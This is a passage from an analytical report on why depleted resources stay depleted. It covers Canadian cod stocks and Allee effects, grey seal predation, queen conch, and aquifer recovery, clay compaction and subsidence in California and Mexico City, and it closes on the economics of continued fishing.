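| Saila–Lorda | 90,400 t (70,300–109,600) | 65,400 t (56,800–73,200) |
| Sigmoidal Beverton–Holt | 86,200 t (67,100–101,000) | 61,600 t (52,600–68,800) |

The choice between the two models matters little, but the choice of limits moves the threshold by about 25,000 tonnes, and the intervals in each row barely overlap. Each interval assumes one set of limits, so the stated uncertainty is too small. The evidence that an Allee effect exists is less sensitive to the limits, and its estimated probability stayed close to 1 under both sets.

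A stock below this threshold can still grow if enough fish survive, because the threshold describes only how many young the spawners produce. St Pierre Bank cod did so in the 1990s. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026), the stock was about 35,000 tonnes in 1993, far below every estimate in the table. Managers closed the directed fishery from August 1993 to May 1997, fishing mortality (F) dropped below 0.02, and by 1995 the stock was back above its LRP of 66,000 tonnes.

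That rebound is only a partial test of the Allee effect. Cod take several years to mature, so most of the fish that rebuilt the spawning stock by 1995 must have hatched before the closure. Managers would have had to wait until the fish hatched in 1993 and 1994 were spawning to see whether a small stock could replace itself, but they reopened the fishery before then. Fishing mortality reached 0.3 in 1999 and 2000. The stock was declining again by 1999 and has been in the Critical Zone since 2000.

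Fishing remained substantial long after the St Pierre Bank cod collapsed. In the 2014–15 season, boats landed about 7,300 tonnes, equal to about a third of the weight of the spawning stock, which current estimates put at only 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes in those years. Scientists at the time believed that the stock was larger. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, gave the fishery its label in March 2016 and suspended it in May 2017. Fishing mortality has been between 0.02 and 0.04 only since 2020, so the stock has had roughly six years of light fishing in the thirty or so since it collapsed.

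Cod aged six and over also weighed 57% less on average in 2021–2025 than in the mid-1980s. Their diet shows signs of food shortage, and the water has warmed since 1990. Silver hake, which prefer warmer water, have overtaken cod as the most abundant predatory fish in the survey. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes this shift to temperature more than to competition, since the two species still overlap little in habitat and diet.

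Recruitment has also changed without a comparable change in the number of spawners. It was 10 to 12 million fish a year in 2015–2017 and has been close to 30 million since 2022, still well below the long-term average of 73 million. The spawning stock was small throughout, so something other than its size must be able to change recruitment nearly threefold. The models of Perälä and colleagues have no term for it.

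Their data have also changed. The latest assessment includes the weights of cod caught near shore, which grow more slowly, and this lowered the estimates of spawning biomass since the early 1990s. If there were fewer spawners in those years than the researchers assumed, each produced more young than they calculated, and the Allee effect in the recent data would be weaker. However, the evidence for an Allee effect was already strong by the late 1970s, and the correction does not affect those data.

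In January 2026 Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated the 3Ps cod stock at 26,700 tonnes, or 40% of the limit reference point (LRP), up from 19,300 tonnes in 2024. The department warned that this was probably an overestimate, because each new year of data had tended to lower earlier estimates. By November the increase looked doubtful. In *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History*, Fagan (2026) reported for the broadcaster VOCM that the main data on spawning biomass were unavailable for 2026, and that preliminary data showed the stock at some of its lowest levels on record with no sign of recovery. Ardis (2026), in *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, reported that the department blamed record ocean temperatures for the stock's low productivity.

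### Southern Gulf cod: one rebound, then none

The cod stock in the southern Gulf of St Lawrence was depleted to a similar size twice but recovered only the first time, so it offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison among the stocks discussed here.

By the mid-1970s, heavy fishing had reduced the spawning stock to about 120,000 tonnes. Managers lowered the quota from 63,000 tonnes in 1974 to 15,000 in 1977, and by 1981 the stock had tripled to 370,000 tonnes. It then collapsed again, and managers closed the directed fishery in September 1993, with 102,000 tonnes of spawners left. By 1997 the stock had grown only to about 120,000 tonnes, although the closure was much stricter than the quota cuts of the 1970s.

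The stock was about equally large at the start of both periods, so a fixed threshold in stock size cannot explain the difference. But Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the natural mortality (M) of adults has risen from around 0.2 in the early years of its record to above 0.8 now. This means that the share of adults dying of natural causes each year has risen from about 18% to more than 55%.

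The decline after 2009 is the clearest case in this report of a fish stock that kept shrinking with almost no catch. Managers had allowed small fisheries from 1998 to 2002 and from 2004 to 2008, then closed the directed fishery for good in 2009, when 36,000 tonnes of spawners were left. From 2009 to 2023, boats landed about 1,450 tonnes, or roughly 100 tonnes a year, while the spawning stock shrank by 24,000 tonnes to 12,000. Catches that small cannot account for the decline, even if unreported catches were several times larger.

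In the department's projections, the stock has a 97% chance of falling below 1,000 tonnes within 50 years even with no fishing. The department calls that level commercial extinction. The projections assume, but do not predict, that growth, recruitment and mortality will stay at their recent levels.

### The case against the grey seals

Neuenhoff and colleagues concluded that grey seals are the main reason the southern Gulf stock has not recovered. The number of grey seals in Atlantic Canada rose from about 8,000 in 1960 to 500,000 in 2014. Seals move between regions, so the researchers used satellite tracking to estimate how much time the seals spent feeding in the southern Gulf. This feeding time rose about sixfold between 1971 and 2010, to the equivalent of about 60,600 seals staying all year.

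The researchers fitted two models to the surveys and catches from 1971 to 2010. In the first, adult natural mortality could drift up or down from year to year for any reason. The second split natural mortality into deaths from seals and deaths from other causes, and used the abundance of seals and cod to calculate how many cod the seals ate. The instantaneous rate of mortality from seals averaged 0.08 a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s and reached 0.66 in 2010, which means that seals were removing 48% of the adult cod each year.

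Two things drove this increase. There were more seals, and each seal took a larger share of the cod as cod became scarcer. In the model, the share of the stock that one seal eats rises 3.4-fold as adult cod decline from 440 million to 49 million. With the type of feeding curve that the researchers used, this means that the share is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{114 + N}$$

where $N$ is the number of adult cod in millions, if their average weight stays the same. At 49 million cod the curve is already close to its top. Even if the stock shrank to almost nothing, the share that each seal takes would rise by only another 43%. Further increases in mortality must therefore come mostly from more seals. In the other direction, the stock would have to grow from 49 million to about 212 million before each seal's share fell by half, and a single good year of recruitment is unlikely to achieve that.

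The growth in seal numbers could explain why southern Gulf cod recovered in the 1970s but not later. At a given stock size, each seal takes about the same share of the cod, but there were far fewer seals in the 1970s. In the worked example, raising the predators' maximum take by a quarter doubled the threshold. The increase in seals was much larger, and could have moved the southern Gulf threshold from below 100,000 tonnes to above it, so that a stock of that size could no longer recover. The failed recovery would then be due partly to a feedback and partly to an outside change, because the seals multiplied for reasons that had little to do with cod.

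Adult deaths can block recovery even when the young do well. In simulations by Kuparinen and Hutchings, recruits per spawner rose normally as the stock shrank, but per-capita population growth fell if adult mortality at low numbers was high enough. The result was similar whether or not the simulated cod could evolve to mature earlier or grow differently. In the most severe case, the stock hardly rebuilt even though adult mortality, including the risk of spawning, rose only from about 0.22 to 0.34 a year, whereas adult mortality in the southern Gulf has roughly quadrupled.

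The weakest part of the argument against the seals is the estimate of how much adult cod they eat. Adult cod made up 8% of the seals' diet by weight in summer samples from inshore waters, and 41% in winter samples from seals feeding close to large gatherings of cod. The researchers assumed an average of 20%. By a rough calculation, 60,600 seals each eating about two tonnes of food a year would take about 24,000 tonnes of adult cod, assuming the 20% figure. The model put the stock of adult cod in 2010 at about 49,000 tonnes, so seals would have eaten about half of it, in line with the 48% above. At 8% they would have eaten only a fifth, and at 41% more than the entire stock, so the winter samples cannot be typical of the year.

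The model fit badly when the researchers assumed that cod made up 5 or 10% of the seals' diet, but this result depends partly on their assumption that deaths from all other causes had returned to their early-1970s level by 2003. After that date, the model had to attribute any remaining excess mortality to seals, and a low share of cod in their diet could not account for it. The researchers also tied the second model's estimates of spawning biomass to those of the first, so their close agreement is not separate confirmation.

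The researchers had reasons for ruling out explanations other than seals. The cod's body condition had improved after the mid-1990s, which counts against starvation. Annual landings had fallen from about 60,000 tonnes in the late 1980s to 125 tonnes, under much closer monitoring. Even if half of the true catch in 2008 had gone unreported, the unreported fish would have explained only about 5% of the estimated natural mortality. Cod have also moved out of the areas where seals hunt most, as they might to avoid being eaten. Natural mortality did not rise among younger cod, which seals also eat, but larger predatory fish had declined and were presumably eating fewer of them.

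The case that grey seals have kept cod in the southern Gulf from recovering is stronger than the case against harp seals for northern cod. In the southern Gulf, the deaths are concentrated among adult cod, which grey seals find where the cod gather in winter, and the deaths increased as the number of seals grew. How much of the mortality the seals cause is less certain than an estimate of 0.66 suggests. In 2024, Fisheries and Oceans Canada still considered grey seals the most probable cause, and noted that the herd that breeds in the Gulf was levelling off while others that feed there were growing.

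Neuenhoff and colleagues also projected the stock with no fishing and with seal numbers either constant or falling by 25%, 50% or 65% over six to ten years. They judged that, even without fishing, the cod would probably disappear from the southern Gulf unless seals declined greatly.

### Two more Canadian cod stocks

Two neighbouring cod stocks are also far below their limit reference points, but boats fished them for much longer. The northern Gulf of St Lawrence stock was once the second-largest cod population in the western Atlantic. Its directed fishery closed from 1994 to 1996 and in 2003, then did not close again until 2022. Boats still fish for cod in 4X5Y, which covers the western Scotian Shelf and the Bay of Fundy. The table gives the latest assessment of each stock, from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* and *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus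 morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024*, both published in April 2026.

| | Northern Gulf | 4X5Y |
|---|---|---|
| Spawning stock biomass (SSB) in 2025 | 21,693 t | 2,666 t |
| Share of the limit reference point (LRP) | 30% | 24% |
| In the Critical Zone since | 1990 | 2008 |
| Directed fishery | Closed since 2022 | Open, quota 660 t |
| Latest reported landings | 84 t (2025–26, preliminary) | 466 t (2024–25) |
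| Main uncounted or uncertain catch | Recreational fishing | Cod caught in lobster traps |
| Outlook with no directed catch | 4% chance of any growth from 2025 to 2028 | 39–58% chance of decline from 2025 to 2027 |

In 4X5Y, continued harvesting is clearly part of the problem. Reported landings weighed about 17% as much as the spawning stock. Lobster boats also catch an average of about 658 tonnes of cod a year, mostly two or three years old. Nobody knows how many survive being thrown back, so scientists ran their projections with death rates of 24.8% and 100%. Ending the directed fishery would cut the chance of decline by 2027 from 68% to 39% at the lower death rate, but only from 75% to 58% if all the discarded cod die.

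Even so, natural causes kill more of the older cod in 4X5Y than fishing does. Their natural mortality (M) is 1.24 a year, so about 71% would die each year without any fishing. That rate is higher than in the southern Gulf, but the evidence on what kills them is much weaker. The loss of adult cod in both places is not enough reason to extend the argument that grey seals are killing the cod from the southern Gulf to 4X5Y.

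Evidence on northern Gulf cod conflicted in 2025. The assessment model, last run in February 2025, estimated only a 4% chance that the stock would grow at all by 2028, even with no catch. But the indicator based on the summer survey rose from 19% of the LRP in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One survey is not enough to tell whether the model was too pessimistic or the survey happened to catch more cod.

Warming may also help some of these stocks and harm others. Bousquet, Chassot and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting the Major Influences of Predation and Environment on Cod Recovery*, modelled how northern Gulf cod respond to harp seals, fishing and the temperature of a cold layer of water that spreads through the Gulf at middle depths. In their model, colder water leaves cod in poorer condition, so they die sooner and reproduce less. Their projections for 2010 to 2040 showed that if the water cooled,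 the stock would remain endangered under the management of the time. If the water stayed as warm as it was or warmed further, the stock could partly recover, but only if fishing and seal predation both fell substantially. On St Pierre Bank, by contrast, the department expects further warming to harm cod.

Bousquet and colleagues thought fishing was then removing most of what the northern Gulf stock produced beyond its natural losses. Both reductions they called for have since partly happened. The directed fishery has closed, and later estimates show harp seals declining. But the closure is only four years old, less time than many cod need to mature, so it is too early to say the stock has failed to respond.

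### Queen conch, where mates are too far apart

The suspected Allee effects in cod stocks work through predators or through causes nobody has identified. Researchers have directly observed a simpler cause in queen conch, a large Caribbean sea snail harvested for its meat and shell. Conch crawl slowly and must meet to mate. Stoner and Ray-Culp (2000), in *Evidence for Allee Effects in an Over-Harvested Marine Gastropod*, surveyed populations of different densities in the Bahamas and saw no mating where adults were sparsest. Above that level, mating became more frequent as density rose, then levelled off.

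This evidence is more direct than a fitted curve of spawners and recruits because divers could watch the step that failed. It also shows why the total number of animals can be a poor guide to breeding, since a thousand conch that might breed normally in one meadow may hardly breed when spread along a coast. Managers could in principle respond by moving adults closer together, which would not help if the cause were poor food or warm water.

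Florida closed its queen conch fishery decades ago, and the species has remained scarce there. That fits an Allee effect, but poaching, damage to coastal habitat and a poor supply of larvae from elsewhere could also keep numbers low. The surveys establish only a component Allee effect, because better survival of the remaining young could make up for the lost eggs.

### A stock that came back

Icelandic cod recovered after their collapse. Sguotti and colleagues attributed this to lower fishing mortality and warming, and thought the stock could recover further if fishing fell below the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield (MSY). The stock lives near the cold limit of the species, where warming tends to help cod grow and reproduce. Managers on St Pierre Bank, unlike those in Iceland, have to wait out a deteriorating environment.

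Two other stocks had also done well by 2019. Northeast Arctic cod were at or near a high stable level, which the researchers credited to warming and effective management. Flemish Cap cod, which live on a bank east of Newfoundland, had recovered suddenly. In the fitted model, warming made jumps more likely in this stock, as it did in most of the stocks that stayed depleted. A chance year of high reproduction can cause an upward jump, but the researchers stressed that fishing must also stay light for a long period so that the fish born that year survive to spawn.

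These recoveries show that collapsed cod stocks can return, but not that lighter fishing alone is enough, because the two most successful stocks also benefited from a favorable climate. The southern Gulf rebound of the 1970s is better evidence for the effect of fishing, since quotas fell sharply while natural mortality was still low. However, that stock was less depleted then than many are today.

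### What many stocks and single stocks can each establish

Only a comparison of many stocks can show how common persistent collapse is. Researchers tend to study the stocks that failed to recover most closely, so a reader who knew only the southern Gulf and St Pierre Bank would expect most depleted stocks to stay depleted. Comparisons can also show that the same influence has opposite effects in different places, as warming does in Iceland and the North Sea.

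The number of stocks overstates the amount of independent evidence. All eight Canadian cod stocks collapsed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in neighbouring waters and under one government, which then closed the fisheries. If an unusually cold period contributed to all eight collapses, they are closer to one test of that cause than to eight. Pooling stocks also mixes different mechanisms. If seals keep one stock from recovering, continued catches a second and warm water a third, the average effect of each cause may look small even though each is enough to prevent a recovery.

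Data from a single stock can reveal the mechanism if the right things were measured. In the southern Gulf, catch records ruled out fishing as the cause of the decline after 2009, and the earlier rebound ruled out a fixed threshold. An average over many stocks could not have established either point. However, data from one stock cannot show whether the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Finding out what kills adult cod in 4X5Y, for example, will require diet samples and catch monitoring from that area.

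## Aquifers: what measurements show after pumping falls

An aquifer is a body of porous rock, sand or gravel saturated with water, according to the ETH Board's *Groundwater levels are sinking ever faster around the world*. Rain and river water seep into it as recharge, and water leaves through springs, streams and wells. The water level is the height to which water rises in a well. Where nothing seals the aquifer from above, this is the top of the saturated ground, and pumping drains the gaps between the grains.

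Many aquifers also contain layers of clay. Clay holds a lot of water but lets it through very slowly, so a clay layer can seal the sand beneath it and keep the water there under pressure. Hydrologists call such an aquifer confined. Water in a well drilled through the clay rises above the top of the sand, sometimes to the surface. Pumping lowers the pressure, and therefore the water level in wells, while the sand stays full of water.

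An aquifer can stay depleted for much longer than a cod stock, though the causes are physical rather than biological. It may refill very slowly, pumping may have permanently compacted its clay, or its water may have turned salty.

### Slow refill

Suppose pumping has lowered the level of an unconfined aquifer by 30 metres, and each cubic metre of ground releases 0.15 cubic metres of water as it drains. The aquifer has lost a layer of water 4.5 metres deep. If recharge adds 10 millimetres a year, replacing that layer takes 450 years after all pumping has stopped. At 50 millimetres a year, it takes 90 years.

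These figures assume that the aquifer keeps all its recharge, which it won't. Galloway and Riley, in *Largest human alteration of the Earth’s surface*, describe the San Joaquin Valley, the southern two-thirds of California's Central Valley. Before people pumped there, recharge was in balance with the water that left through streams, plants and evaporation. As an aquifer refills, such outflows resume. If they grow in proportion to the recovered level, and match recharge once the aquifer is full, the missing water $D$ shrinks from its starting value $D_0$ as

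$$D = D_0 e^{-t/450}$$

where $t$ is in years. Half the water is back after about 312 years, and more than a third is still missing after 450.

Reducing pumping may not be enough to start a recovery. If users take 40 millimetres a year from this aquifer and recharge is 10, the level falls by 20 centimetres a year. If they halve their pumping, the level still falls by about 7 centimetres a year. If they stop pumping, it rises by at most about 7 centimetres a year.

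Measured groundwater levels have also fallen faster than they have risen. Jasechko, Seybold and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid groundwater decline and some cases of recovery in aquifers globally*, compiled records from about 170,000 wells in countries that account for roughly 75% of the world's groundwater pumping. They could compare trends before and after 2000 in 542 aquifer systems. Where levels have fallen this century, they have dropped by an average of 0.2 metres a year, compared with a rise of 0.05 metres a year where levels have risen. At 0.05 metres a year, regaining 30 metres would take 600 years. But people still pump many of the rising aquifers, so this rate doesn't show how fast aquifers would refill if pumping stopped completely.

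Groundwater levels tend to fall fastest where recharge is slowest. They were falling by more than half a metre a year in 24% of aquifer systems in arid climates, but in under 1% of those in humid climates. Recharge can also change. *Decline in Iran's groundwater recharge* documents falling recharge in Iran, where researchers reported overpumping as early as the 1970s. In the Indus basin, by contrast, leaks from unlined irrigation canals add to recharge.

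Levels in a confined aquifer can recover much faster, but much less water has to return. In the late 1960s, canals brought river water to farms in the western San Joaquin Valley, and farmers pumped less. Between 1967 and 1974, the level in the deep confined aquifer rose by up to 200 feet (61 metres). *Estimating the permanent loss of groundwater storage* (Smith, Knight and colleagues, 2017) lists measurements of the valley's sediments that can be used to estimate how much water such a rise needs. A 60-metre rise takes a layer of water about 6 metres deep in an unconfined aquifer, but about 0.3 metres deep in a confined one 500 metres thick, where the water only has to restore the pressure.

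### How falling pressure squeezes clay

The weight of the ground above a clay layer rests partly on the clay's grains and partly on the water between them. If $\sigma_T$ is the total weight per square metre and $P_p$ is the water pressure, the load on the grains is

$$\sigma_e = \sigma_T - P_p$$

When the water level in a confined aquifer falls by one metre, the pressure drops by about 9.8 kilopascals. The ground above still weighs the same, so the grains carry roughly an extra tonne per square metre.

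If the load stays below the largest the clay has carried before, the layer thins slightly and expands again when the water pressure returns. Under a larger load, the grains slide into a tighter arrangement and stay there. This permanent compaction begins when the water level falls below its previous low, which hydrologists call the preconsolidation head. Sand rarely compacts this way at the pressures typical of aquifers.

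Specific storage ($S_s$) is the volume of water that a cubic metre of ground releases for each metre the water level falls while the ground stays saturated. In the San Joaquin Valley's clays, the part that comes from compression of the clay averages 0.000015 per metre while the compression is reversible and 0.00093 per metre once it is permanent, about 62 times as much. If the water level drops 20 metres below its previous minimum, a clay layer 10 metres thick eventually thins by about 19 centimetres. If the water level then rises 20 metres, the layer regains about 3 millimetres.

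The water squeezed out of the clay flows into the sand and reaches the wells. Galloway and Riley compare extracting this water to mining, because people can extract it only once.

### Why the ground keeps sinking

Clay drains through its top and bottom faces. When the pressure in the surrounding sand drops, the outer part of the layer adjusts first and the middle much later. The time needed for the whole layer to adjust is approximately

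$$\tau = \frac{S_s (b/2)^2}{K_v}$$

where $b$ is the thickness of the layer and $K_v$ measures how easily water moves vertically through it. With $S_s$ = 0.0005 per metre, $b$ = 10 metres and $K_v$ = 0.000001 metres a day, τ is 12,500 days, or about 34 years. The averages that Smith and colleagues report for the valley's clays are somewhat higher, at 0.00093 per metre and 0.00000123 metres a day, and give about 52 years. In the standard theory, about half the compaction takes place in the first fifth of this time and about 93% by the end of it.

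Because the formula squares the thickness, thick layers take far longer than thin ones. With the valley's average values, the delays are:

| Thickness of clay layer | Time to adjust |
|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 years |
| 5 m | 13 years |
| 10 m | 52 years |
| 20 m | 207 years |
| 30 m | 467 years |

The thickest clay layers in the drillers' logs that Smith and colleagues examined were about 30 metres. The clay's properties also vary so much that, across the full range of values they report, a 10-metre layer could need from 11 to 9,000 years.

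The ground can keep sinking after water levels stabilise, and even while they rise. Near Cantua Creek, in the western San Joaquin Valley, the level in an observation well rose by more than 200 feet between 1968 and 1974, but the ground sank another 2 feet (0.6 metres). Water in the middle of the clay was still at a higher pressure than water in the surrounding sand, so the clay kept draining.

Researchers have disagreed about how long the ground keeps sinking after water levels fall. Work in the 1980s suggested decades, while several later studies suggested only years. Lees (2022), in *Development and Application of a 1D Compaction Model*, tested this with a model of the ground near Hanford, in the San Joaquin Valley. He and his co-authors built it from well logs, water levels going back to the 1950s and satellite measurements of sinking. In the simulation, the ground sank more than 6 metres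 between 1952 and 2017, according to the Stanford GEM Center's *1D Compaction Modeling of Subsidence in California’s San Joaquin Valley*. Lees concluded that the clay compacts for decades to centuries after levels fall, and that levels have to recover somewhat, not just stabilise, before sinking slows significantly.

A partial recovery in the water level may slow the sinking a lot. The level in the lower aquifer fell by 40 metres over the period, then rose by 10 metres in the wet years of 2016 and 2017. The rate of sinking dropped by more than half, Lees told Landers (2022), reporting for the American Society of Civil Engineers. This makes sense if the rate depends on the difference in pressure between the clay and the sand. If the pressure in the middle of a clay layer matches a water level 20 metres above the sand's, a 10-metre rise in the sand's level halves the difference.

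Two wet years at one site are weak evidence for how long the slower rate would last. The forecast of centuries is also an extrapolation, because the researchers calibrated the model on a 65-year record. The result from Cantua Creek does not depend on the model and is enough to show that the ground can keep sinking when water levels are stable.

### How much storage the Central Valley lost

Smith and colleagues estimated how much storage the southern San Joaquin Valley lost during a drought. They mapped the sinking of the ground with satellite radar and found that it sank by up to 85 centimetres between June 2007 and December 2010. They used records from 945 wells to estimate how far water levels had dropped, then calculated how much of the sinking could be reversible from the measured properties of the sediments.

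Their lowest estimate, which assumed that all the clay had had time to respond, was that 54% of the sinking was permanent. Their preferred estimate allowed for slow drainage and put the permanent share at 98%. As a check, they examined 18 wells with records long enough to estimate the previous lowest water level. An older method based on that level gave a permanent share of 89% for these wells, and theirs gave 91%.

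The permanent loss was between 0.41 and 0.75 cubic kilometres of storage, or 5 to 9% of the groundwater pumped from the area in those years. The researchers attributed all the sinking to falls in water level after 2007, because GPS stations had not shown significant delayed sinking. Lees's results make this doubtful, as does the researchers' own calculation that only 36% of the clay would respond within two years. Some of the compaction may have come from pumping decades earlier, but this would not change the size of the loss, because delayed compaction is just as permanent.

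The loss is a small part of what the aquifer system holds. Permanent compaction was at most 0.78 metres, in sediments 470 to 760 metres thick. With the 30% porosity that Smith and colleagues assume, this is about 0.3 to 0.6% of the water in the ground. Losses were greater over a longer period. *Land subsidence in the San Joaquin Valley, California, as of 1972* (Pugh, Poland and colleagues, 1975) reports that by 1970 the ground had sunk more than 28 feet (8.5 metres) in the worst-affected place. In sediments of the same thickness and porosity, that would be about 4 to 6% of the water. Nearly all the loss is in the clay, so the sand and gravel that supply most wells keep their capacity.

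The lost water matters more in a drought than its share of the total suggests. USGS's *The effect of artesian-pressure decline on confined aquifer systems* explains that a confined aquifer releases far more water the first time its level falls than when the level later falls through the same range. With the valley's average values, 100 metres of clay eventually release a layer of water about 9 centimetres deep for each metre of the first fall, but only 1.5 millimetres for each metre of the second. In one of the areas that sank most, about a third of the water pumped came from compaction.

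Farmers in the western valley ran into this problem in the drought of 1976–77. Water levels had recovered almost to where they were before pumping began, so when canal deliveries fell, the farmers went back to their wells. They pumped only a third of the peak annual volume of the 1960s, but levels dropped by more than 150 feet (46 metres) over a large area, compared with about 10 feet a year in the deep aquifer around 1960. Galloway and Riley attribute the rapid drop to lost pore space. Pressure in a confined aquifer always falls quickly when pumps restart, which probably explains part of the difference, but lost pore space would make the same pumping lower the level further.

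Sinking slowed greatly in the 1970s but did not stop for good, because people increased their pumping again. The Los Angeles Times' *Groundwater pumping is causing land to sink at record rate* (2024) reports that large parts of the valley have sunk at a record pace since 2006. Because the recent sinking reflects both old and new pumping, the years after 1968 are a better test of what happens when pumping falls.

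### Mexico City

People also still pump groundwater under Mexico City, but how fast the city sinks no longer seems to depend on how much they pump in a given year. In *Over a Century of Sinking in Mexico City*, Chaussard, Havazli and colleagues (2021) combined 115 years of ground surveys with 24 years of satellite radar and 14 years of GPS data. They found that sinking rates had been mostly constant since at least 1950, reaching 50 centimetres a year in some places, and had no direct relationship with pumping or changes in water level. The ground sank faster where the upper clay layer was thicker. The satellite data showed no significant rebound, so the researchers concluded that the sinking was almost entirely irreversible.

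In 2021, Larry O'Hanlon wrote in Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the clay is the bed of an ancient lake and is about 100 metres thick. Chaussard and colleagues forecast that it will take about 150 years to compact fully, and that the ground could sink by up to another 30 metres. IFLScience reported that the clay has compressed by 17% so far and should eventually reach 30%. A layer originally 100 metres thick would then have only about 13 metres left to compress, so 30 metres is probably an extreme for the thickest clay. With the San Joaquin Valley's average values, a 100-metre layer would have a delay of about 5,000 years. The clay under Mexico City evidently drains much faster, so a delay measured in one basin does not reliably predict the delay in another.

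Mohammad Khorrami of Virginia Tech and his colleagues concluded instead that pumping is the main cause of the sinking, Humberto Basilio reported in Eos in 2023. They combined satellite radar with measurements of the basin's gravity, which weakens slightly when the ground loses water. Their estimate of pumping since 2014 ranged from 1 to 13 cubic kilometres a year. Enrique Cabral, a co-author of the 2021 study, objected that gravity satellites are suited to much larger basins. Jasechko and colleagues give the satellites' resolution as coarser than 150,000 square kilometres, which supports his objection.

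The two conclusions are compatible because pumping lowered the pressure beneath the clay, and the clay has been adjusting ever since. A century of pumping can therefore have caused the sinking even if the sinking does not respond to year-to-year changes in pumping. Chaussard and colleagues expected the sinking to continue unless water levels returned to shallow depths. Even then, they saw no hope of recovering most of the lost height or the clay's lost storage. OPB's *Mexico City is sinking so quickly, it can be seen from space* (2026) reports that the city has been sinking for more than a century.

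### When the water turns salty

An aquifer can refill and still be of little use if its water has become too salty for drinking or irrigation. Near a coast, fresh groundwater flowing towards the sea holds back the heavier salt water. Sea water is about 2.5% denser than fresh water, so in a simple balance each metre of fresh water above sea level supports about 40 metres below it. Lowering the fresh water level by one metre can eventually let the salt water rise by about 40 metres.

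After pumping stops, the salt water retreats only as fast as fresh water pushes it out. If it has moved 2 kilometres inland and the fresh water flows back at 12 metres a year, a plausible speed in gently sloping sand, the retreat takes about 170 years. Even then some salt remains, because it has spread into clay and other fine sediment and leaks back out slowly.

Salt can also enter an aquifer from above. In the San Joaquin Valley, excess irrigation water carries farm chemicals and concentrated salts down into the shallow aquifer. Lees raised with Landers the option of pumping more from the shallow aquifer so that levels in the deep one could recover. In Lees's model, 84% of the sinking came from the deep aquifer, so this could slow the sinking considerably, but farmers would then rely on the more polluted water.

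Replacing spoiled water takes longer than refilling drained ground. Saturated sand with 30% porosity holds the equivalent of 9 metres of water in every 30 metres of depth. Recharge of 10 millimetres a year would take 900 years to replace that water once, twice as long as refilling the drained aquifer in the earlier example.

In Mexico City, compaction contaminates the groundwater. Groundwater once flowed upwards under natural pressure, but pumping has lowered the pressure so far that salty, polluted water from the clay now drains down into the aquifer that supplies the wells. This would presumably continue after pumping was reduced, until the pressure in the aquifer recovered.

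### Where levels have risen

Jasechko and colleagues found many aquifers in which levels have risen or are falling more slowly than before. The 542 systems with long enough records divide as follows:

| Trend in 1980–2000 | Trend since 2000 | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Falling faster | 30% |
| Falling | Falling more slowly | 20% |
| Falling | Rising | 16% |
| Rising | Rising | 13% |
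| Rising | Falling | about 21% |

If the direction of each trend were random, water levels would fall and then rise in a quarter of the systems, so the 16% that reversed do not by themselves show that better management works. Jasechko and colleagues used similar reasoning to show that accelerating declines are more common than expected by chance, occurring in 30% of systems rather than 12.5%. Weather matters too, since more than 80% of the systems with accelerating declines had received less rain and snow since 2000 than before.

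Individual cases are better evidence. In the Bangkok basin, groundwater levels fell in the late twentieth century and rose in the early twenty-first, which researchers attribute to pumping fees and well licensing. Of the cases Jasechko and colleagues describe, this is the closest to a fishery closure, because the rules acted on what users took. Levels also rose in Iran's Abbas-e Sharghi basin after managers brought in water from a dam, and west of Tucson, Arizona, after managers put water into the ground, but these cases are more like restocking a fishery. In Saudi Arabia's Eastern Saq aquifer, policies to reduce farmers' demand for water may have helped to slow the decline but did not reverse it.

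Water levels have fallen since 2000 in about 71% of the 542 aquifer systems with long records, though the decline has slowed in 20% of the 542. Upmanu Lall of Columbia University, who was not involved in the research, told Fortune (2024) that depletion "continues unabated in most areas of the world". He is right that most of these aquifers are still losing water, but "unabated" is too strong given the slowing. In the larger set of 1,693 systems, levels fell by more than 10 centimetres a year in 36% and rose by more than that in 6%.

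Water levels can recover without the aquifer regaining its lost storage. By the mid-1970s, levels in the western San Joaquin Valley had nearly returned to where they were before pumping began, but the clay had regained little of its thickness. Wells measure water pressure, not clay thickness, so the rise in Bangkok's water levels doesn't show how much storage the basin has permanently lost. Rising groundwater can also flood coastal cities, or waterlog farmland and bring salt into the soil.

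### Persistence without a second stable state

Aquifers have no equivalent of the Allee effect, because rain, unlike the recruitment of young fish, does not depend on how much of the stock is left. Even a completely drained aquifer would start to refill once pumping stopped, and in the simple model above it would refill fastest at the beginning, when outflow is lowest. It can still stay depleted for centuries, because the missing volume is so large compared with the recharge.

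Adding enough fish to a depleted stock can lift it past the threshold above which it recovers on its own. A depleted aquifer has no such threshold, so adding water only shortens the time it takes to refill.

Compaction has a critical point, the previous lowest water level. Falling below it causes permanent damage but does not start a self-reinforcing decline. The clay stops compacting once it has adjusted, and the water can later fall to the same level with little further compaction. Managers can look for this point in old well records, whereas data from a large fish stock may contain no sign of its threshold. Smith and colleagues caution that gaps in the Central Valley's records make the previous low hard to estimate. The land can also sink while the water stays just above that low, because the middle of a thick clay layer may not yet have adjusted to it.

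The condition of the ground thus depends on its history. At the same water level, a basin where pumping once took the water to a new low will have thinner clay than one where it did not. This resembles hysteresis, except that the clay never regains its former thickness, even if conditions improve.

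## Economic and political records: what kept pressure on and made recovery costly

Economic and political pressure can affect a collapse at three points. While the stock shrinks, boat owners may keep fishing because stopping would cost them more. After the collapse, people may prefer to take the few remaining fish rather than wait for the stock to rebuild. Workers and towns may still be losing income long after the fish begin to return. Each of these can happen without the others, though people often tell them as one story. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

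### Why boats keep fishing a shrinking stock

A boat that is useful only for fishing is worth keeping at sea as long as its catch pays for fuel, crew and repairs. Suppose a boat costs its owner $100,000 a year in loan payments and $150,000 in running costs, and cod sells for $2 a kilogram. Nobody would buy the boat without expecting to catch at least 125 tonnes a year. But the owner has to repay the loan whether or not the boat fishes, so once he has bought it, he does better to keep fishing as long as he catches more than 75 tonnes a year. If catches fall in proportion to the stock, the stock can shrink by another 40% after people stop buying new boats before the existing boats stop fishing.

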